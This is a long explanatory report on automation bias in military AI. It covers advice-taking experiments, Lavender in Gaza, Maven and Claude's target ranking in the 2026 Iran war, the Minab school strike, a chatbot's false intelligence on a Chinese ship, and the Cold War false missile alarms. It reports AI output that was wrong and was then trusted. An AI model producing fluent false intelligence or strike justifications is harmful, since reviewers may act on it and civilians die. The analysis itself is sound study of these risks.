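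People who prefer information from humans may still rubber-stamp advice from an AI. Suppose officers approve 90% of strikes proposed by human analysts and 80% of those proposed by an AI, whether or not the proposals are sound. They are more cautious with the AI, but they still approve four out of five of its bad proposals. Their caution counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI was more reliable than the analysts.

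The disappearing gap also has two possible explanations. The extra detail may have helped participants judge each strike on its merits, so they relied less on who had proposed it. Or it may simply have reassured them about the AI, which would be harmful if the AI was wrong.

Other studies of the US military measure trust rather than reliance. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. It used a conjoint design, varying several features of an imagined AI system at once to find out which ones affected the officers' opinions. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

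Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (Modern War Institute, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment of this kind, in which service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. It also reports that Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, covering how it is used, for what outcomes and with what oversight. These surveys can show what officers want from an AI system, but not how they would act on its advice.

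In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants' comments are weak evidence of how far a robot's moral advice influenced them. Participants were sceptical of the advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed it blindly, and those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. But people seldom describe themselves as following anything blindly, and someone who has taken advice can usually find a reason for it afterwards.

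### Why the rates differ so much

To make the published rates easier to compare, the last column gives the same measure for each experiment, which is the share of answers people would otherwise have got right but got wrong when the advice was wrong, out of all the answers they would otherwise have got right. These are rough estimates calculated from the published figures.

| Participants | Published rate | What it counts | Right answers lost to wrong advice |
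|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 3.9% | Changes to match wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | About 10% |
| Civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | 9.0% | The same | About 35% |
| Drone operators (Holbrook and colleagues) | 58.3% | All reversals when the robot disagreed | About 53% |
| Chatbot users (Shaw and Nave) | About 80% | Wrong answers followed by people who had opened the chat | About 33% |

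The range narrows from 4–80% to 10–53%, and the chatbot users no longer stand out. The last row includes people who never opened the chat, so it measures the effect of having a faulty chatbot available rather than of reading its answer. *Black Box Warfare* is not in the table because it compares approval of human and AI proposals rather than of correct and incorrect ones.

Some of the remaining difference depends on how easily people could check the advice. In the aircraft test, cadets could compare a wing with a guide. The drone operators, who deferred most, had only their memory of a symbol that had been on screen for less than a second. Many of their reversals would not count as "automation bias" under the stricter definition, which covers only errors that a person could have found with reasonable effort. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that being able to check is not enough by itself,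 since many people didn't test the chatbot's answer even though anyone could have done so with a little arithmetic.

Time pressure explains less than one might expect. In the harder aircraft rounds, participants saw less of the aircraft and had seven seconds instead of ten, but they changed their answers after AI advice only about 3.5 percentage points more often. The drone operators had no time limit. However, a three-second difference is too small to show what happens when an officer has one minute instead of an hour, or has three other screens to watch.

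When people see the advice probably matters too. In the aircraft and drone tests, people gave an answer before they saw any advice, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot while they were still working on the problem. Targeting software that draws its box as soon as the video appears also gives advice before people have settled on an answer, so the cadets' low rate may not apply to it.

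Incentives could also affect how carefully people check advice. West Point rewarded cadets for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right, and half of them finished within 12 minutes. A cadet with little to gain from accuracy might accept advice to save effort, or ignore it for the same reason. The low rate therefore doesn't show how carefully cadets would check advice when mistakes had consequences.

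### What hypothetical decisions leave out

No lives were at stake in these experiments, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants do respond to imagined consequences. Holbrook's operators were less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", and the Israeli personnel grew warier of the AI as the expected collateral damage rose. Real deaths might make officers more careful still. But a real officer may also fear for soldiers the target could kill, and a superior may ask him why he let the target escape. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey in simulated situations, so its participants faced neither pressure.

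People may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching, as one reader of Schneier's post objected. An officer who suspects a study is about blind trust in AI has a reason to look sceptical. Simulations may reduce this problem by giving participants a task besides answering questions. *Do AI enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices*, from the Australian Army Research Centre, describes experiments that recorded whether people in a simulated battle chose to shoot, on the grounds that earlier work had relied only on surveys.

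Most of the advice-taking experiments also gave people a lot of wrong advice. The aircraft adviser was wrong about half the time, and when Holbrook's robot disagreed with someone, it was wrong roughly 72% of the time. A military would not knowingly field software that inaccurate. Its officers would use a better system for months and might see hundreds of correct labels before a false one. If steady accuracy makes people stop checking, as the earlier research on automation suggests, officers could follow a larger share of the system's mistakes than people do in a short experiment, although the system would make fewer of them.

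An army that used one of these rates to predict how often its own analysts would accept wrong advice could therefore be badly wrong. Suppose software mislabels 10 vehicles in every 100. At the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3%, analysts would accept fewer than one wrong label per 100 vehicles. At the drone operators' 53%, they would accept about five. To choose between these rates, the army would need to know what its analysts can see, how long they have and how often they have found the software wrong.

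These experiments also tested people one at a time. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure might pass on every AI error without being biased herself. They suggest testing for this in future laboratory experiments with teams.

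## What happens when AI proposes targets faster than people can check them?

Most of the experiments gave each person one piece of advice at a time. A targeting staff works through a list, and if software makes the list longer while the staff stays the same size, each target gets less attention. The average is simple to calculate:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 / targets

In a hypothetical example, 12 reviewers each work 10 hours a day, or 7,200 minutes in total. If analysts propose 60 targets a day, each target gets two hours of review time. If software raises the number to 600, each gets 12 minutes, and at 3,000, each gets 2.4 minutes.

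In practice, most targets would get less than the average. If an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a weapons planner must each look at every target, each of them gets four of the 12 minutes. Hard cases also take time away from easy ones. If 60 of the 600 targets are apartment blocks that need an hour each, the other 540 get under seven minutes each.

The formula also gives the number of reviewers a given standard requires. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours, which 42 people could do in one eight-hour shift. That is not many people for a large headquarters, so fast software doesn't force an army to cut review short. But those 42 people have to know how to check a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, calls targeting a moribund career field and says he could barely find people for targeting posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's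 *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

### The case for these systems

The best-known figure in Maven's favour comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 CSET study, that about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

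The comparison measures how much work the cell got through, but it doesn't show whether the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000. It does show how much labour an army could redirect. If the corps had kept 200 people and assigned 180 of them to checking, they could have spent three person-hours on each of 600 targets in a 10-hour day.

Software might also prevent errors directly. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps would send entries that look wrong to a person. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. It has already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That person gave no figures, so it is unclear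 how many errors the function misses or how many sound targets it flags.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, proposes using AI as a permanent "red team", a group that attacks its own side's plans to find their flaws. The software would test each recommended strike against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Software that sorts the options also determines which ones a commander sees.

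The strongest argument for AI help is that people can make serious mistakes without it. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because analysts had mistaken an aid worker for a militant. They had watched his car for about eight hours, far longer than any reviewer in the invented example would have.

In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to find the address of a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show that the embassy had moved three years earlier, and no reviewer noticed either problem.

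These cases show that people make terrible errors without AI, but not that AI would have prevented them. Showing that would require comparing the rate of wrong strikes with and without the software, against similar targets. The closest public figures are the Pentagon's 2024 data on object recognition, in which human analysts did better than Maven.

A lower error rate can still mean more wrong strikes if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose a staff without software approves 100 strikes, of which five are wrong. With software it approves 1,000, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, but four times as many strikes have hit the wrong target. A defender of the system could reply that it also found 885 more real targets, and that destroying them may have shortened the war. Whether that justifies the 15 additional wrong strikes depends on the military value of the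 extra targets.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender deals with people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that a target-generating machine had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. Before that, he said, the military had produced about 50 a year. At those rates, a staff of the same size would have about 1/730 as much time for each target.

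The main source on Lavender is an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correctly identified. The army then allowed officers to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

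One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks. It would catch a woman the system had listed by mistake, but it would miss every wrongly listed man.

If the sample's error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. Abraham's sources did not say how many people on the list the military attacked, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The error rate could also have changed as officers lowered the score needed to put someone on the list.

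The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

This dispute is partly about wording, since software that cross-references sources could also produce a score. The disagreement about checking is more serious. The military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did, so both could be telling the truth if units didn't follow the rules. Outsiders can't settle the question without records of how long officers spent on each name and what they looked at.

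Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they don't show automation bias. These officers did not believe that Lavender was always right. They said the army knew about the errors, accepted them and told staff to go ahead. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds under such an order may have a realistic view of the software. It is plausible that some officers also came to trust it too much, but that is an inference from the speed of their checks.

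A later account gives more weight to how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier Gaza conflicts, it found, officers could sometimes risk five civilians and only rarely 10 or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they remained lawful. Abraham's sources had also described limits of 15 or 20 civilians for junior militants.

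Another invented example shows why such limits can matter more than errors in identification. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, 100 of them aimed at men who are not militants, and each strike kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 5,000 bystanders and the 100 misidentified men, or 5,100 civilians in all. Catching every misidentification and cancelling those strikes would have saved 600 people, while refusing strikes likely to kill more than one bystander would have saved at least 4,000, even with the identification errors left uncorrected.

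This reading also fits the experiments with Israeli personnel, who were warier of AI than of human intelligence officers. People can distrust a machine and still approve a very destructive strike that their commanders permit. AI may instead have contributed by supplying enough names to sustain the bombing under the looser limits.

### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces had used Maven in large strikes before the Iran war. On the night of 2 to 3 February 2024, they hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had said this publicly about individual strikes. Iraq's government said that the strikes had also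 hit civilian sites.

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was much larger. Senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven included Claude, Anthropic's large language model. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

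A draft justification for an attack can mislead a reviewer in the same way as the reasons in a fluent intelligence summary. If Claude works from a record that wrongly describes a building as a naval headquarters, it can write a sound justification for attacking a naval headquarters. A lawyer who reads the draft will find nothing wrong unless they also check what the building is.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said people kept the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

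The War on the Rocks article calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure applies only if one person approved every target in turn without a break. If 50 people had shared the work, each target could have had 72 minutes. Much of the review should also have happened before the war began, and a July letter from Senator Tim Kaine, published by his office (2026), refers to "preselected lists of targets". The 86 seconds therefore measure the pace of the bombing, and how long anyone spent on a particular target remains unknown.

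The number of AI-generated targets is also uncertain. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. AI may not have found every target hit that day.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base.

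Counts of the dead differ. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Amnesty International's count of 156, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. In March, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 175 or more.

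By early March a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was probably responsible. People briefed on it told The New York Times (2026) that they still did not know why the military had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. The fullest account since then is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times in September and based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The officials described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

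The critical failure began years before the war. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database, according to a letter to the Pentagon released by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

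| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school building inside the military compound |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Before 28 February 2026 | Staff put the site into Maven, still labelled as a Guard facility; it emerges among the recommended targets for the first day |
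| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds |

The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, but an analyst looking at its map could easily have assumed that the map showed everything the military knew about Minab.

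Old imagery may be only part of the explanation. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, after the walls had gone up and someone had painted a playground on the tarmac. An attentive reviewer might then have seen enough to question the label, unless the imagery was much less sharp than the commercial images that reporters examined.

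The published reporting does not establish that AI nominated the school. The building's false label came from the military's own records, and staff entered the site into Maven with that label. According to the officials, it then "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That could mean an algorithm ranked it highly, or that officers chose it while working in Maven. EconoTimes says more firmly that Maven itself included the site among its recommendations, but it is summarising the same Bloomberg investigation.

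Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the outdated data. Military Times quotes them alongside Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge, who made a similar judgement. The Belgrade bombing is a reason to take this view seriously, because an outdated database led staff to strike the wrong building long before Maven existed. But the outdated data doesn't explain why nobody caught the error, and software could have affected that even if it had no part in choosing the school.

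### Was Minab a case of automation bias?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven's AI, and that some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If an officer saw no warning and concluded that the record was current, that was an omission error.

The source of this expectation is unclear. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often come to believe things about them that don't match the contract. An officer who sees Maven reconcile 150 streams of data may reasonably assume it also compares their dates.

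But in July, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old records, and that senior commanders had set them aside to move quickly. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." The sources said this decision directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

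Those commanders went ahead despite the machine's warnings to check, which is the opposite of deferring to it. It would also be wrong to call this algorithm aversion, because CNN's sources blamed haste and did not suggest that anyone doubted the warnings.

Each account could be true of different people. A commander may have known about the warnings and waived them for a whole group of targets, while a junior officer working in Maven never saw them and assumed that nothing was wrong. The reporting does not establish whether the warnings appeared on Maven's screens. If they did not, their absence would have misled the junior officer about a risk that his superiors had already accepted.

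The warnings may also have been too common to be much help in picking out the school. Aydogan writes that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than 10 years old. If, for example, 700 of 1,000 records carried the warning and five of those 700 sites had become civilian, fewer than one in 100 warnings would have been on a civilian site. Commanders who saw the warning on most of the list could have come to treat it as a formality.

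They could still have acted on it. At 20 minutes each, 700 checks would take about 29 people one eight-hour shift. Re-verifying a target properly can take much longer if someone has to order new satellite images, but a brief search might have been enough at Minab. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Analysts had begun updating the records before the war, starting with mobile and more threatening targets. This order made some sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a building's use can also change. The school was therefore a low priority for checking, even though it was a high priority for attack because planners wanted to cripple the Guard's navy on the first day.

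Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from 10 people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. In five 10-hour days, 10 people could have spent 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent only three minutes on each. The officials said staffing was only part of the reason the team didn't review the site, because planners had also decided not to involve it. It is uncertain whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

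The Decoder mentions another check, target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Military doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom did it.

The evidence for the outdated record, the unconnected databases and the missing civilian-harm review is fairly good, although it comes from unnamed officials. Automation bias is harder to establish. The officials' phrase "relied too much" is a judgement about what people were thinking, and they have released nothing that would let anyone test it. Bias would be a convincing explanation if staff had checked Maven's recommendations less carefully than targets from other sources. But if they gave every target the same brief check because they had been told to hurry,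 the deadline would explain the failure just as well.

The number of articles blaming AI does not make that conclusion more certain. The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* both repeat Bloomberg's findings. Counting them as separate confirmations is like an analyst treating two labels on a map as independent evidence when both come from one sensor. CNN's account draws on its own interviews and puts more blame on commanders.

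In September, the UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. It did not determine what part AI had played.

The Pentagon's findings could help, but they may be incomplete. Investigators submitted their report in April, according to the letter from Schiff's office. In July, military leaders had still not ordered a standard intelligence review that would help determine what had happened, three sources told CNN (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In October, senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to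 give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on.

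## Could misplaced trust in AI start or widen a war?

The school in Minab was in a country the United States was already bombing. A similar mistake about a country outside the war could draw that country in. According to CNN, a chatbot's error during the same war led American forces to prepare to board a Chinese ship.

### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources.

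An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, using information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it, Ynetnews says in its summary of CNN's story. Officials treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

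According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials found the error when they looked at the intelligence more closely, shortly before the operation was due to begin. CNN could not establish what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

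There were at least six points at which someone could have caught the mistake.

| Stage | A check that could have worked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest or asks a nuclear specialist | The error survived |
| AI drafts the report | The analyst states in the report that a chatbot identified the cargo | Officials found out about the chatbot only later |
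| The report goes out | A second analyst reads the underlying intelligence first | The report circulated with the error |
| Officials receive it | They ask what the claim rests on | They treated it as regular intelligence |
| Planners prepare to intercept | They require a second, independent source | Aircraft took off |
| The boarding is about to begin | Officials re-examine the intelligence | They found the error |

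Only the last check is known to have worked. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. An earlier review, if there was one, may have missed the error.

It is also unclear who made the final check and why. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts, while Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report does not explain how the error came to light. The check may have been a routine review of the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a safeguard worked, though very late. But if it happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report might go unnoticed.

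Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description plausibly fits the analyst, if the manifest contained enough information to expose the mistake. It does not fit the officials who received the report if they did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, because they would have been trusting a colleague's work. A warning about over-reliance on AI would not have helped them in that case. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source.

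The officials also needed to know why the analyst had picked this ship. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear weapons components, and a chatbot flags 90% of those ships and 1% of all others. Only about 8% of its alerts would be correct. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to a group where one ship in 10 carried them, about 91% would be correct. Officials can't tell these cases apart if a report gives the chatbot's conclusion without the reason for the search.

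One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". This is a judgement about how China would have responded, and two earlier mistakes suggest war was far from certain. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but neither side fired. The bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade did not lead to war either. But after the false report, a boarding party could have met resistance, and people might have died on a Chinese ship during a war that had already put American forces on alert.

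The *Yinhe* case also shows that an intelligence service can make this kind of mistake without AI. That time, the Americans had weeks to discover the mistake. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so in 2026 they could probably also have waited a few hours for a specialist to read the manifest, unless the ship was about to reach port.

### Responses since the report

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. Engadget also asked the Defense Department for comment, according to its article *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*.

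Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to investigate the ship incident, the Minab strike and any other undisclosed failures. Their letter cites public reports and refers to "potential AI-hallucination", meaning false output that sounds credible. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The letter adds no new evidence, though the senators may know more than they wrote because they sit on committees that oversee intelligence and defence.

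On 29 October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump about his own use of chatbots. They called the ship incident a near-miss that "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and asked for a briefing by 11 November (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Their party won both chambers in the midterm elections and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the original report and the chatbot's output.

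Until someone produces those records, the many articles about the ship amount to one account, because they all retell CNN's. They also differ on a detail that could help identify the tool. Ynetnews says the system drew on classified intercepts in government databases, which would suggest a government tool. The Indian Express says the analyst fed the classified material to the chatbot, which an analyst could in principle have done with a commercial product.

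One source told CNN that the incident was not isolated. Officials also said there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, and that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. These claims come from the same reporting, but an inspector general could test them by searching other reports for similar errors.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

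Military staffs had both trusted and doubted computers in more dangerous situations decades earlier. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described two of its failures in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the plane meant to serve as the president's command post in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers meanwhile contacted the satellite and radar stations that would have picked up a real attack. None had detected a launch, and the alarm was over in about six minutes.

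The second failure began on 3 June 1980. Screens at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from land, while the Pentagon's screens showed launches from submarines. A computer chip costing less than a dollar had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other headquarters. The faulty chip was putting twos in the missile count where there should have been zeros.

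Neither system used AI or gave advice in the modern sense, but the officers, like someone reading an AI-written warning, had to decide whether an alert reflected a real attack or a fault in the machine. Hart and Goldwater counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. That experience gave the officers practice and good reason to check the next alarm.

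### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, judged it a false alarm. Keating writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he did telephone army headquarters, but to report a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

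Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Operators who watched for launches by other means told him they had seen nothing. He also distrusted the warning because it was so strong, and he found it hard to believe that it had passed nearly 30 required levels of checks so quickly. He was required to rely on the computer. He was not sure he was right, and later put the odds that he was at about even.

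Petrov saved the world, as people often say, only if his superiors would have believed a warning and fired. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would have waited for more evidence than the satellites alone could give. Petrov still kept a false warning from reaching them at a time of great tension between the two countries. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that things might have gone differently with one of them on duty, so his story is weak evidence that another officer would also doubt the machine.

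### What made doubt possible

Independent sensors did the most to end the NORAD alarms. The false attack in 1979 came from a scenario written to look real, so it would have convinced an officer who knew what to expect from a Soviet attack. The raw data from the satellites and radars exposed it. In 1980 the headquarters with the alarm could call another with a separate display. The disagreement between the displays was a clue that the alarm was false, because a real attack should have appeared on both.

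Modern software might remove such a clue. A program that combines conflicting feeds into one map could choose one of the two missile counts, or average them, and an officer would never learn that they had disagreed. The chatbot in the ship incident did something similar when it combined intercepts with open sources. Although it drew on several sources, the claim about the cargo was one system's judgement, so asking it to review its own report would have added little.

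Petrov's belief about how an attack would look mattered more in 1983. But such beliefs can also mislead. The crew of the Vincennes had heard that Iranian F-14s might attack, and they mistook an airliner for one. An officer in the middle of a war with Iran might also have expected a shipment of nuclear components. Prior beliefs help when they describe a real event in enough detail for someone to notice what is missing. Petrov could count the missiles, but an officer with a short report on a ship's cargo may have no such detail to check.

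The last requirement was time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. The officers at NORAD needed about six minutes for their check in 1979, and Petrov said he was certain only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Having time made a check possible but did not guarantee one. The officials dealing with the ship probably had longer than Petrov or the NORAD officers, yet they sent aircraft before examining the intelligence closely.

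### Does AI make a crisis more dangerous?

Some researchers expect AI to shorten deliberation and spread false certainty. Keating argues that the kind of error that may already have killed civilians in Gaza and Iran could cause a world war in a confrontation between the United States and China. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) worry about groupthink, in which people stop questioning a shared view. A leader's advisers may be reluctant to object to a recommendation that seems to come from a neutral machine and that everyone else has accepted.

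Others expect better information to make war less likely. In *The role of artificial intelligence in nuclear crisis decision making* (2024), Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI could help leaders correct misperceptions and understand an opponent's fears. For example, software might show a leader that troop movements resembling attack preparations took place at the same time in each of the last five years. Supporters add that governments can train users to question the software. The low rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice partly supports this, although that experiment could not show that training was the cause.

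The two sides disagree partly about what happens to the time AI saves. Suppose leaders have 10 minutes before missiles arrive, and staff need six of them to put together a picture of the attack, leaving four minutes to think. If AI does the staff's work in one minute, the leaders have nine. But suppose the rival also uses AI and can now act after five minutes. The leaders must then decide within five, so they again have four minutes to think, and people have done less of the work behind the picture of the attack. The optimistic case is therefore stronger when a physical limit, such as missile flight time, sets the deadline than when each side shortens it by trying to act faster than the other.

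They also disagree about rare errors. If an intelligence service issued 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year, one in 1,000 contained a false claim serious enough to provoke military action, and reviewers caught 99% of these, one such claim would get through every 10 years on average. So even a service with excellent software and careful reviewers could face a serious risk over a few decades. Supporters can reply that human analysts also make such errors, as in the *Yinhe* case, and that AI may prevent more of them than it causes. Nobody has the figures to settle this, because governments rarely publish their near-misses, and a crisis that good advice prevented may leave no trace.

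Analysts who see AI errors every week can get better at spotting them, but a head of government may face one nuclear crisis or none, and so cannot learn from repeated crises when to trust the software. Exercises with deliberately wrong advice could give leaders some practice, if they attended. *Black Box Warfare* reports Israeli experiments in which military personnel became warier of AI as the possible harm grew. That offers some reassurance, but the participants were judging strikes on individual targets, with no rival government about to respond.

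### What wargames have found

In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders in an imagined conflict, which lets researchers study crises that are otherwise too rare and dangerous to study. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then gave language models the same crisis and compared their choices with the experts' choices.

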